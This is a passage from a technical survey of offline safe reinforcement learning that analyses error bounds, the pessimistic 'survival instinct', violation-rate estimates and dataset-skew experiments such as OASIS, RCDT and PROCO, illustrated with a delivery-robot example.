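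Lucky outcomes cause a different error, which more data do not remove. Suppose the aggressive action in the illustration has a one-in-ten chance of ending with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. Then 0.8% of the data are lucky aggressive decisions with the requested outcome, compared with the 2% that are ideal. A policy conditioned on (4, 1) takes the aggressive action 29% of the time, and its average cost is about 2, twice the limit. Because the ideal action is so rare, even a small share of lucky outcomes from a more common action can make up a substantial part of the data with the requested outcome.

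Choosing a different target doesn't always help. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with the rate set to 2%, the good action makes up 2% of the data and succeeds 98% of the time, while the bad action makes up 98% of the data and succeeds 2% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks each half the time. Their guarantee for unlimited data therefore requires an almost deterministic environment, and it weakens as the target gets rarer.

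*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to joint targets for reward and cost. With $n$ trajectories, the difference between achieved and requested returns is a bias plus a random term proportional to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. The bound on the bias grows as the target's density in the data falls. The random term has a mean of zero, so the cost can land above or below its target. The paper's plots for trained CDT policies show violations on one task, excessive caution on another and both on a third.

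The PLS method keeps the same network settings as CDT but searches for better targets in test runs. With a cost limit of 20, the usual targets gave a normalised cost of 2.23 on AntCircle, and the search lowered it to 0.77. On HopperVelocity, the policy had been over-conservative with the usual targets, which gave a normalised reward of 0.68 at a cost of 0.12. The search raised the reward to 0.83 at a cost of 0.42. But the search needs trials in the real environment, so the complete method is not purely offline.

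### A bound on the cost gap

The direction of the error is also missing from the bound in OASIS, where Yao and colleagues compare the expected discounted cost of a learned policy, $V_c^{\pi}$, with that of the best policy within the limit, $V_c^{*}$. Equation 9 of the paper is

$$|V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{*}|\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{\text{TV}}(d^{D}\,\|\,d^{*})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s))\big]\Big).$$

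The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions,

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Each distance is 0 when the two distributions it compares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The first compares how often each state appears in the dataset with how often the best policy visits it. The second compares the actions of the learned policy and the best policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. Both distances are multiplied by a factor made up of the largest cost of a single step, $C_{\max}$, and the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

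The one-decision illustration has only one state, so the first distance is zero. The clone's actions differ from the best policy's by $\tfrac12(0.90+0.08+0.98)=0.98$. With $C_{\max}=5$ and no later steps, the bound is 9.8, but the actual gap is only 0.58, because the clone has a cost of 0.42 and the best policy a cost of 1. A policy that chooses the aggressive action 98% of the time and the ideal one otherwise has the same distance and bound, but its cost is 4.92. The bound applies to the absolute value of the cost gap, so it is the same for both policies even though one is far below the limit and the other far above it. Determining the direction requires further information, such as whether the data are conservative or tempting.

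The bound is also loose for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest step cost of 1, the factor is 200, so the two distances must sum to less than 0.005 to guarantee a gap of less than 1.

One step of the proof is doubtful. The proof first derives a distance between the states visited by the learned policy and those visited by the best policy. Yao and colleagues then replace the learned policy's states with the dataset's, arguing that the learned distribution generally lies between the other two. They don't prove this, and it can fail. For example, the dataset and the best policy might both keep the robot on the pavement all the time, while the learned policy has a 1% chance per step of rolling into the road, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the published bound is 2, but the learned policy's expected discounted cost is about 50. The inequality holds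 if it uses the learned policy's own state distribution, but an offline learner cannot observe that distribution.

Other guarantees bound the reward lost and the constraint violation separately. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), both bounds grow with a coverage constant $C$ and shrink with the square root of the number of samples. $C$ is the largest weight that the method may give to recorded data, and these weights are like the ratios in COptiDICE. A policy that always takes an action that makes up 2% of the data needs a weight of 50.

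The next table shows how several guarantees scale, with everything else held constant. The last row, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison, is an earlier result for a pessimistic critic. That result applies to a version of the algorithm that nobody can run efficiently.

| Approach | Error bound proportional to | Data needed if good behaviour becomes ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
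| Conditioning on a target | $\alpha^{-1}N^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as much |
| Weighting recorded data | $C\,n^{-1/2}$ | about 100 times as much |
| Pessimistic critic | $C^{1/2}N^{-1/2}$ | 10 times as much |

These are upper bounds, so actual methods may need far less data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root in their result is necessary.

### The survival instinct

Pessimistic algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that could lead outside the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this implicitly constrains the algorithm, which approximately solves a problem where every state-action pair missing from the data has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is zero. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data over the long term a survival instinct.

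This tendency can produce safe behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues took recorded data from a simulated hopping robot and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Policies trained on these data often did better than both the behaviour policy and a clone of it, and they kept the robot upright for longer. Recordings ended when the robot fell, so a policy could stay within the data for long only if it kept the robot upright.

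The guarantee requires that the data include every state and action that the best policy visits and that the algorithm be pessimistic enough. The data must also be positively biased, which means that any policy that nearly solves the hidden problem with any of the wrong rewards considered is also nearly optimal for the true reward. Under these conditions, both the loss of reward and the chance of leaving the data become small as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. Staying within the data means staying safe only if every state in the data is safe and some safe policy can remain among those states.

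The last condition matters for logs with interventions, where the record of a dangerous approach ends in a safe state with no continuation. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to the states leading to that endpoint, while a behavior-cloned policy repeats the approach.

Some datasets lack a positive bias. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot ran, so staying within the data didn't favour good policies. In most cases, the algorithms trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the behaviour policy and the clone.

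In mixed data, the survival instinct does not protect against recorded violations. The aggressive action in the illustration makes up 8% of the log, so it lies within the data. A pessimistic algorithm that knows the true reward but not the cost may choose it every time, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 5. Removing every transition with a non-zero cost leaves only the careful action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The policy is then safe but over-conservative, because the filter enforces a cost limit of 0 instead of the actual limit of 1.

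Li and colleagues tried such a filter on the SafetyGymnasium data in DSRL. They removed all transitions with non-zero cost and ran two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best offline safe method for each task, and costs were generally low except on the Circle tasks. They call these results preliminary.

Pessimism can also increase the effect of the skew. One algorithm in their paper subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in the data. Suppose the illustration's log has 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are careful and 20 ideal, and the score is reward minus cost. Before the penalty, the ideal action scores 3 and the careful action scores 1. But the ideal action's penalty is 6.7 times as large as the careful action's, so if the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ exceeds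 about 10.5, the algorithm rejects the ideal action only because it is rare.

### Cost estimates from few violations

Rare violations make it hard to estimate cost at all. Suppose a log contains $n$ independent episodes without a single violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean log is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

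$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05=2.996$. A hundred clean deliveries are compatible with a violation rate of about 3%, and a thousand with about 0.3%. If each crash had a cost of 500, a 3% crash rate would make the average cost 15, which is above a limit of 10, even though the log contains no costs.

The bound depends on the number of episodes rather than transitions, because a thousand steps of one delivery share the same weather, route and pedestrians and so are not independent tests. It also applies to the behaviour policy, so assessing a learned policy that prefers a different action requires evidence about that action. For example, in a log of 1,000 independent decisions with no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.33% for the 900 careful actions but 14% for the 20 ideal ones.

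A learner that ignores this uncertainty and uses the recorded average will estimate a violation rate of zero for the ideal action. If the true rate were 5%, 20 samples would contain no violation about 36% of the time, and the policy would then adopt the action with no sign of the risk. An algorithm that uses an upper bound on cost, as COptiDICE does, may instead reject the action even if it is perfectly safe.

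### Assumptions behind the results

Every guarantee of near-optimal reward here requires coverage. The target's share must be above zero, the coverage constant must be finite, and the data must contain the best policy's actions. *Certified Safety Curation* likewise concludes that offline data limit what any method can achieve. Wider coverage is not always better, because the survival instinct protects best when the data contain no violations, even though a cost critic needs recorded violations to learn where unsafe behavior begins.

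The worked examples also treat every state and action separately, whereas neural networks generalise across them. A robot can therefore still learn to steer from low-reward deliveries, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect generalisation to help with rare high targets if the policy class is simple enough. Generalisation can also hurt, because a network that has learned that careful actions have low cost may predict the same for aggressive actions, which are rare in its training data. Li and colleagues' theory leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, a problem that has to be solved during training.

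The theorem by Wachi and colleagues and the $3/n$ bound both assume independent episodes. The filter that thinned the DSRL data can break this assumption because it selects trajectories by their total reward and cost, which partly depend on luck. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a collision in 100 of 1,000 otherwise identical runs, and the filter deletes half of the 900 clean runs. The collision rate in the remaining data is then about 18% instead of 10%. A cost critic trained on these data would overestimate the danger, no matter how many trajectories it had.

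## Experiments that change what the dataset contains

Researchers can test the effect of skewed data by removing or adding data and retraining the same algorithms. These experiments suggest that two datasets with equally low cost can lead to opposite failures. A policy mainly loses reward when the data lack rewarding behaviour, but it can break the limit when they lack violations, because it never learned where behaviour becomes unsafe.

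### Four versions of the data in OASIS

Yao and colleagues used data mainly from DSRL to make four versions of the dataset for each of two tasks, BallCircle and CarCircle. The full version covers the whole range of reward and cost. The tempting version has few safe trajectories, the conservative version lacks high-reward trajectories, and the hybrid version has few with medium reward and medium cost. The paper shows each version as a scatter plot but gives no cut-offs or trajectory counts, so it is unclear how strongly each version is skewed.

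OASIS replaces such data with data generated by a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. In training, the model receives short sequences of recorded states with random noise added, together with each sequence's reward and cost, and learns to predict the noise. A quarter of the time it receives no reward or cost, so it also learns to work without them.

To generate a new sequence, OASIS takes a recorded state, fills the following states with noise and removes the noise in small steps. Each step combines two estimates of the noise:

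$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,\varnothing)+g\,[\epsilon(x,y)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)].$$

Here $x$ is the noisy sequence, $y$ is the requested cost and reward, and $\varnothing$ means no request. With $g=1$, only the estimate for the request remains. A larger $g$ increases the request's effect on the estimate.

The generator produces a sequence of states without actions. A second network infers the action between each pair of consecutive states, and two more networks predict the reward and the cost. For the delivery robot, the generator might join the fast start of a reckless trip to the careful finish of a different trip. The inferred action may not lead from one state to the next, so the quality of the data depends on all four networks.

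Yao and colleagues request costs within the cost limit and rewards within the range in the recorded data. They then train BCQ-Lag on the generated transitions. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier for cost to the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which restricts the policy to actions like those in the data.

### Results on tempting and conservative data

Yao and colleagues' main results use tempting data for six tasks and a cost limit of 20. They include a comparison of BCQ-Lag trained on the recorded data, on data generated by OASIS, and on data generated by a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Each cell below gives normalised reward, as a share of the highest reward in the dataset, and then normalised cost.

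| Task | Recorded data | CVAE data | OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.01 / 3.31 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

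BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks with the recorded data, on five with the CVAE data and on none with the OASIS data. Since the learning algorithm was the same, the data probably account for most of the difference. The CVAE produced similar data whatever cost and reward the team asked for, while the OASIS data changed with the request. On CarCircle, a low-cost request kept the positions OASIS generated inside the safety boundary, and a high-reward request moved them towards the edge of the circle, where the robot earns the most reward.

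The amount of reward lost varied widely between tasks. The policy kept nearly all of its reward on CarCircle, but on DroneRun its reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13. OASIS had the highest reward of any safe method on five tasks. On CarRun, CDT did better with the recorded data, reaching a reward of 0.96 at a cost of 0.67.

Some of the safe results are also close to the limit. The CarCircle cost of 0.89 has a standard deviation of 0.59 over three training runs, so at least one run may have exceeded the limit. In a separate test, changing the number of denoising steps hardly affected reward, but the cost on BallCircle ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

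All of these figures are for data that are too risky. Results for the conservative data appear only in a bar chart for BallCircle and CarCircle, and the paper gives no numbers for them. Yao and colleagues write that most baselines still failed to learn a safe policy across the different conditions and that OASIS had the highest reward among the safe methods, but they don't discuss the conservative data separately. The evidence from OASIS on the low-cost skew therefore comes from one of four dataset types on two of six tasks, and it doesn't show how much the skew reduced reward or how much of that reward the generator recovered.

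The success on tempting data may not carry over to conservative data either. A tempting dataset gives the generator examples of fast driving and a few safe trajectories. A conservative dataset may contain no fast driving, so a request for high reward would require the generator to extrapolate beyond its training data. The theoretical guarantee for the generator assumes that some request produces states close to those of the best policy, which is least plausible when the data lack rewarding behaviour. The cost labels are also less reliable, because a cost network trained mostly on slow driving could label a fast, dangerous sequence as harmless. The policy would then learn from that sequence as an ideal example.

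On BallCircle, again with tempting data, BCQ-Lag also learned a good policy from an OASIS-generated dataset less than 2% as large as the original. The baselines got much worse when they trained on small random samples of the recorded trajectories. But the comparison favours OASIS, because its generator had already learned from the original dataset. It shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can be enough for the last stage of training, but not that the whole method needs little data.

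### Removing trajectories by reward

A second set of experiments removes trajectories from the data without generating new ones. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested BC, CDT and its own method, RCDT, on DSRL's five velocity tasks.

RCDT takes a target reward and cost as input, like CDT, and adds three terms to the training loss. The first is a weight for each trajectory,

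$$W_\tau=e^{aR(\tau)}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(c-C(\tau))}},$$

where $c$ is a reference cost and $a$ and $b$ set the sensitivity to reward and cost. The second factor is ½ for a trajectory exactly at the reference cost, close to 1 far below it and close to 0 far above it. Two trajectories within the reference can therefore differ by at most a factor of two on account of cost, and reward decides the rest. This avoids the problem with weighting by $e^{-\text{cost}}$, which favours the most timid behaviour.

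The second term rewards actions to which a critic assigns high value, and the third penalises actions for which a cost critic predicts high cost. The penalty's weight adapts like a Lagrange multiplier, but to a fixed reference level. The user can still choose a different cost limit at deployment.

Bai and colleagues also derive a bound on how closely a policy conditioned on a target reward and cost matches that target. As in the result by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the bound gets worse as the target becomes rarer in the data. As stated, it does not guarantee safety, because the inequality for cost limits only how far the policy's cost can fall below the target, not how far it can rise above it.

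The team ranked trajectories by total reward, then removed some in two different tests. One test kept only the lowest 80%, 70% or 60%. The other kept only the two ends of the ranking, so its "20%" setting contains the top 20% and the bottom 20%, or 40% of the trajectories. The "100%" setting is the original dataset. The table gives averages over the five tasks, calculated from the published results, with reward listed before cost.

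| Trajectories kept | Share of the dataset | BC | CDT | RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.78 / 6.36 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.24 |
| Lowest 80% | 80% | 0.76 / 4.28 | 0.75 / 0.48 | 0.78 / 0.32 |
| Lowest 70% | 70% | 0.73 / 5.29 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.29 |
| Lowest 60% | 60% | 0.71 / 3.19 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Top 30% and bottom 30% | 60% | 0.72 / 4.18 | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.83 / 0.40 |
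| Top 20% and bottom 20% | 40% | 0.62 / 2.99 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.53 |
| Top 10% and bottom 10% | 20% | 0.62 / 6.81 | 0.73 / 0.31 | 0.80 / 0.63 |

Two of the settings keep 60% of the trajectories, and comparing them shows that losing rewarding behaviour mattered much more than having less data. RCDT's average reward was 0.83 when the middle 40% was missing, almost as high as with all the data, but 0.70 when the top 40% was missing. CDT's reward fell by a similar amount, and its cost was about twice as high without the top trajectories as without the middle ones.

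The averages hide large differences between tasks. With only the lowest-reward 60% of trajectories, RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on HopperVel and from 0.68 to 0.43 on SwimmerVel, but hardly changed on Walker2dVel. CDT did better than RCDT on SwimmerVel in this setting, with a reward of 0.63 and a cost of 0.76. On HalfCheetahVel, CDT's cost rose to 1.64, above the limit, although the team had removed only the highest-reward trajectories. One possible explanation is that the policy still received a high target reward that the remaining data could not support. Removing high-reward trajectories can therefore also lead to violations when a method takes a target reward as input.

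RCDT compares best with CDT on HopperVel with the top and bottom 20%. CDT had a reward of 0.24 and a cost of 1.50, while RCDT had a reward of 0.66 and a cost of 0.86. But CDT's cost dropped to 0.27 in the harder 10% setting, so its violation does not follow a steady trend, and the table does not report the spread across training runs. If the costs are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, as in the main tests, RCDT could also have violated the strictest limit despite averaging 0.86.

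Across the 30 combinations of task and thinned dataset, BC exceeded the cost limit in 29, CDT in two and RCDT in none. With the middle trajectories missing, RCDT still had a higher cost than CDT in 11 of 15 cases. Its reward was at least as high as CDT's in all 15, and the gains came mostly from using more of the permitted cost.

The experiments don't show which part of RCDT makes it robust, because the team tested the parts separately only on the original data. On HopperVel, removing the trajectory weights left the reward almost unchanged at 0.79 but raised the cost from 0.45 to 0.78. Removing the cost penalty raised the cost to 0.54. Every version with two of the three additions earned a reward of at least 0.77, compared with 0.61 for CDT.

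Neither test creates a dataset of mostly low-cost trajectories, because the ranking ignores cost. Cloning the lowest-ranked 60% still produced costs 2.0 to 5.4 times the limit on four of the five tasks. The test that keeps both ends of the ranking resembles the hybrid data in OASIS, with a gap in the middle. Keeping only the lowest-ranked trajectories is closer to the case of missing reward, but many of those trajectories earned little reward and still broke the limit.

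DSRL includes filters that change a dataset's density and outliers. Stronger density filtering tests whether an algorithm can learn from fewer trajectories, not how well it learns from mostly low-cost data.

### Data without violations

Xue and colleagues studied the opposite gap by removing all unsafe data from 17 datasets. The datasets still contained safe but infeasible states, where a violation has become unavoidable, so the training data included the dangerous approach but not the collision that followed.

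Some algorithms try to identify such states with a feasibility value. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ is unsafe now and negative or zero if it is safe. The feasibility value is the worst $h$ that the robot will meet from that state if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t).$$

If this value is positive, no policy can avoid a violation. An algorithm can learn it step by step with a Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state and action from the value of the next state:

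$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h^*(s')\},\qquad V_h^*(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a').$$

The maximum carries a violation back to earlier steps, and the minimum assumes that the robot will take the safest available action. Suppose $h$ is 1 in unsafe states and −1 in safe ones. If a collision in $k$ steps is unavoidable, the value is at least $-1+2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 0.94 three steps before the collision and is positive up to 68 steps before it, so the algorithm detects the danger in advance.

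If the data contain no violations, $h$ is −1 everywhere. Every update then also gives −1, so the algorithm rates approaching an obstacle as no more dangerous than standing still. More data without violations would not correct this.

### A written cost function and simulated violations

PROCO (Xue and colleagues) supplies the safety violations missing from the dataset. It uses a language model to write a rule for identifying unsafe states, and a learned model of the environment to predict how the robot might reach them.

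The language model receives a description of the task and its safety rule and writes a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. Under the prompt's instructions, near misses also count as unsafe. The team then tests the program on up to 100 unsafe transitions, all of which it should detect, and on the safe dataset, where it should label 10% to 30% of the samples as unsafe. If the program fails either test, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. For one Push task, the first version was too lenient and the second too strict, and the final version used thresholds of 0.45 metres from a hazard and 0.6 metres from a pillar.

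The test on unsafe samples can also reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the program. In Walker2dVelocity, the speed is recorded at the end of a step, and the robot may have gone faster during the step. A rule with a 5% margin below the speed limit detected only 98 of the 100 violations, and one with a 10% margin detected 99, so the language model widened the margin to 15%. Even a rule that detects all 100 could miss about 3% of violations, by the $3/n$ bound, and more if the samples are not independent.

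Next, PROCO trains seven models of the environment on the safe data and keeps the five most accurate. Starting from recorded states, it adds noise to the policy's action and uses one of the models to predict the next state. It labels the simulated transition unsafe if any of the five models predicts a state that the written rule flags. It keeps only the unsafe simulated transitions and trains the feasibility value on them and the relabelled recorded data.

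Each simulation lasts one step, because prediction errors accumulate over longer ones. In the navigation tasks, where the environment is harder to predict, longer simulations led to more violations. The wide safety margin partly makes up for the short simulations, since it brings the nearest "unsafe" state closer to the recorded ones. The Bellman update then carries information about unsafe states back to earlier states.

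PROCO uses the simulated data only to learn what is unsafe. Its reward critic and policy learn from recorded transitions, whereas OASIS trains its policy entirely on generated data. When Xue and colleagues used all the simulated data for every part of training, the policies remained safe but earned much less reward.

### Results on the 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three existing methods, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. FISOR is Zheng and colleagues' feasibility-guided method. LSPC learns to generate safe actions and then searches among them for rewarding ones, and CAPS trains a policy with several outputs and chooses one that meets the cost limit. The baselines also included BC, CDT and CCAC, which deliberately overestimates cost. The aim was zero cost, but the team counted a policy as safe if its total cost divided by 10 was at most 1, so a "safe" policy could still have ten violations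 per episode.

Each cell gives normalised reward and then normalised cost.

| Task | BC | LSPC | LSPC + PROCO | CAPS | CAPS + PROCO | FISOR | FISOR + PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.13 / 5.20 | 0.16 / 4.37 | 0.09 / 1.28 | 0.13 / 3.37 | −0.03 / 1.13 | 0.49 / 11.50 | 0.01 / 1.15 |
| PointButton2 | 0.28 / 6.68 | 0.32 / 10.04 | 0.14 / 3.02 | 0.18 / 4.90 | 0.02 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 14.69 | 0.08 / 2.76 |
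| PointGoal1 | 0.58 / 3.30 | 0.71 / 3.10 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 3.49 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 5.70 | 0.35 / 0.96 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.53 / 8.07 | 0.59 / 8.55 | 0.11 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 5.81 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 17.10 | 0.08 / 0.38 |
| PointPush1 | 0.24 / 4.65 | 0.17 / 2.21 | 0.16 / 2.09 | 0.19 / 3.96 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 3.70 | 0.17 / 0.86 |
| PointPush2 | 0.22 / 3.70 | 0.13 / 5.76 | 0.15 / 1.79 | 0.18 / 3.58 | 0.09 / 1.61 | 0.27 / 6.61 | 0.12 / 0.30 |
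| CarButton1 | −0.09 / 3.32 | −0.05 / 6.51 | −0.03 / 1.92 | 0.06 / 4.51 | −0.02 / 2.02 | 0.47 / 28.01 | −0.03 / 0.60 |
| CarButton2 | −0.09 / 4.64 | −0.17 / 2.49 | −0.11 / 1.88 | −0.12 / 4.02 | −0.09 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 25.96 | 0.00 / 0.99 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.36 / 2.15 | 0.47 / 1.58 | 0.20 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 2.15 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 4.10 | 0.13 / 0.02 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.22 / 2.96 | 0.25 / 3.85 | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.18 / 3.41 | 0.07 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 14.56 | 0.03 / 0.52 |
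| CarPush1 | 0.19 / 1.10 | 0.19 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 2.39 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 1.91 | 0.16 / 0.93 |
| CarPush2 | 0.08 / 4.14 | 0.09 / 3.63 | 0.12 / 1.30 | 0.11 / 3.67 | 0.03 / 1.50 | 0.39 / 8.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.46 / 5.70 | 0.62 / 6.75 | 0.05 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 7.98 | 0.03 / 0.08 | −0.05 / 4.51 | 0.02 / 0.12 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.35 / 1.33 | 0.08 / 2.19 | 0.17 / 5.86 | 0.66 / 8.22 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 3.23 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
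| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.95 / 4.27 | 1.03 / 45.52 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 9.17 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.03 / 16.13 | 0.48 / 0.00 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.69 / 2.67 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 2.08 | 0.78 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 2.83 | 0.15 / 5.71 | 0.09 / 0.58 |
| AntVelocity | 0.98 / 11.54 | 0.99 / 11.44 | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 13.25 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 1.01 / 10.47 | 0.52 / 0.00 |
| Average | 0.36 / 4.44 | 0.38 / 6.99 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 0.38 / 4.96 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0.14 / 0.60 |
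| Safe tasks | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

The clones broke the limit on every task, even though their training data contained no violations. On AntVelocity, the clone had about 115 violations per episode. The AntVelocity data probably include many steps just below the speed limit and many steps of acceleration, so a small error can push the robot over the speed limit. CDT was safe on one task and CCAC on three.

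FISOR, which relies on a feasibility value, did worse than BC on average and was not safe on any task. Results with the full data suggest that the missing violations caused much of this poor performance. On HalfCheetahVelocity, Bai and colleagues report that FISOR trained on the full dataset earned a reward of 0.89 at zero cost. When the violations were removed from the training data, FISOR earned 1.03 but committed about 161 violations per episode. The two papers may use different settings, but Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they put unsafe data back in stages. With few violations in the data, PROCO was much safer than FISOR alone. With all of them restored, adding PROCO to FISOR only traded some reward for more safety.

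PROCO made most policies safer but greatly reduced their reward. FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of the original reward came from dangerous behaviour, so a policy within the cost limit could not have kept all of it. But FISOR with PROCO was clearly over-conservative on Walker2dVelocity, where it earned a reward of 0.09, while LSPC without PROCO earned 0.80 at zero cost on the same data.

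PROCO was less safe than the original method in three cases. It raised LSPC's cost from 2.19 to 5.86 on HopperVelocity and from 0.00 to 2.08 on Walker2dVelocity, and CAPS's cost from 0.39 to 2.83 on Walker2dVelocity. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO cannot make a method less safe by underestimating the feasibility value, but a trained policy can also fail in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

Without the checks that let the language model revise its first cost function, FISOR with PROCO was safe on eight tasks instead of 15, and its average cost was 1.45 instead of 0.60. Safety also fell when the team left out the environment model or stopped asking for a wider margin. Results were similar with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, but DeepSeek R1 led to more violations.

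### Missing reward and missing danger

A low average cost can hide either gap. Suppose one delivery company drives all its robots slowly, and another drives its robots fast but has a supervisor stop them just before each near-collision. Neither log contains any cost, but a policy cloned from the slow robots will probably be safe and earn little reward, while one cloned from the fast robots will have near-collisions without the supervisor.

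The two companies also need different remedies. The first needs examples of fast driving within the limit, which a warning about danger would not supply. The second already has examples of fast driving and needs to know which states come too close. Adding more high-reward data or giving more weight to its fastest trips instead could make its policy more dangerous.

A log can have both gaps, for example if it contains slow trips and interrupted fast ones. PROCO's results show that it is hard to close one gap without opening the other. PROCO uses a wide margin that leads it to label 10% to 30% of the safe data as unsafe, and some of the best behaviour within a cost limit may lie in that margin.

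### Artificial gaps and real logs

The gaps in these experiments are simpler than those in real logs. In the PROCO tests, the original policies often did break the limit, and the researchers then removed those violations from the data. The remaining data still show how the robot moves close to a hazard, which helps the environment model predict the next step. A careful human driver may never come that close, and the model would then have to extrapolate. The team could also check the written cost function against 100 violations supplied by the simulator, which real logs may not contain.

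A simulator also provides the true cost and lets researchers run the finished policy repeatedly, so they can find out that a clone trained on data without violations has 115 violations per episode. A hospital or a delivery company would have to estimate the violation rate from its log before deployment, and a log without violations provides little evidence for that estimate.

The experiments change what the data contain more than they change the proportions. OASIS's conservative data lack rewarding trajectories, the RCDT tests delete whole parts of the reward ranking, and the PROCO tests delete violations. None keeps the same good trajectories while adding increasing numbers of cautious ones. They provide good evidence about missing coverage, but they don't establish how much harm a large majority of cautious transitions does when the rewarding ones are still there.

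## Experiments that draw some transitions more often than others

Reweighting does not change which states and actions the dataset covers. If a policy improves when training draws the same good trajectories more often, their small share of the dataset was limiting its performance. Researchers first ran such tests on tasks with rewards but no costs.

### Weights based on reward

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an increasing share of poor data affects a learner. For each of two simulated robots, they built five datasets of a million transitions each by mixing recordings of an expert and of a policy that acts at random. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, the performance of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic algorithm, fell. But the number of expert transitions also fell, from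 500,000 to 100,000, so the drop in performance could be due to the smaller share of expert data, the smaller amount of it, or both.

Their remedy is to group similar transitions into clusters and draw each transition with probability proportional to $1/n^{\eta}$, where $n$ is the size of its cluster. With clusters of 900,000 and 100,000 transitions, uniform sampling ($\eta=0$) gives the small cluster 10% of the draws, $\eta=0.5$ gives it 25% and $\eta=1$ gives it half. Raising $\eta$ favours rare data, good or bad, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the policy may overfit to them.

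Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, choose weights by reward instead of rarity. They learn a density ratio $w(s,a)$, which compares how common a transition would be in a better policy's dataset with how common it is in the actual one. COptiDICE estimates a similar ratio and then clones the weighted actions. Hong and colleagues found that such cloning performed worse than ordinary offline algorithms, even with plenty of expert data, so they use the ratio to weight the loss of an existing algorithm. The weights maximise

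$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda_F\,(w(s')-w(s,a))^2\big]-\lambda_K\,D_{\text{KL}}(D_w\,\|\,D),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $D_w$ is its weighted version, and $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_K$ set the strength of two penalties. The first term favours transitions with high reward. The first penalty discourages a high weight on a transition when the state that follows has a low weight, or the reverse. If the delivery robot earns most of its reward on the last street, for example, the steps that lead there also need weight. The KL penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare transitions.

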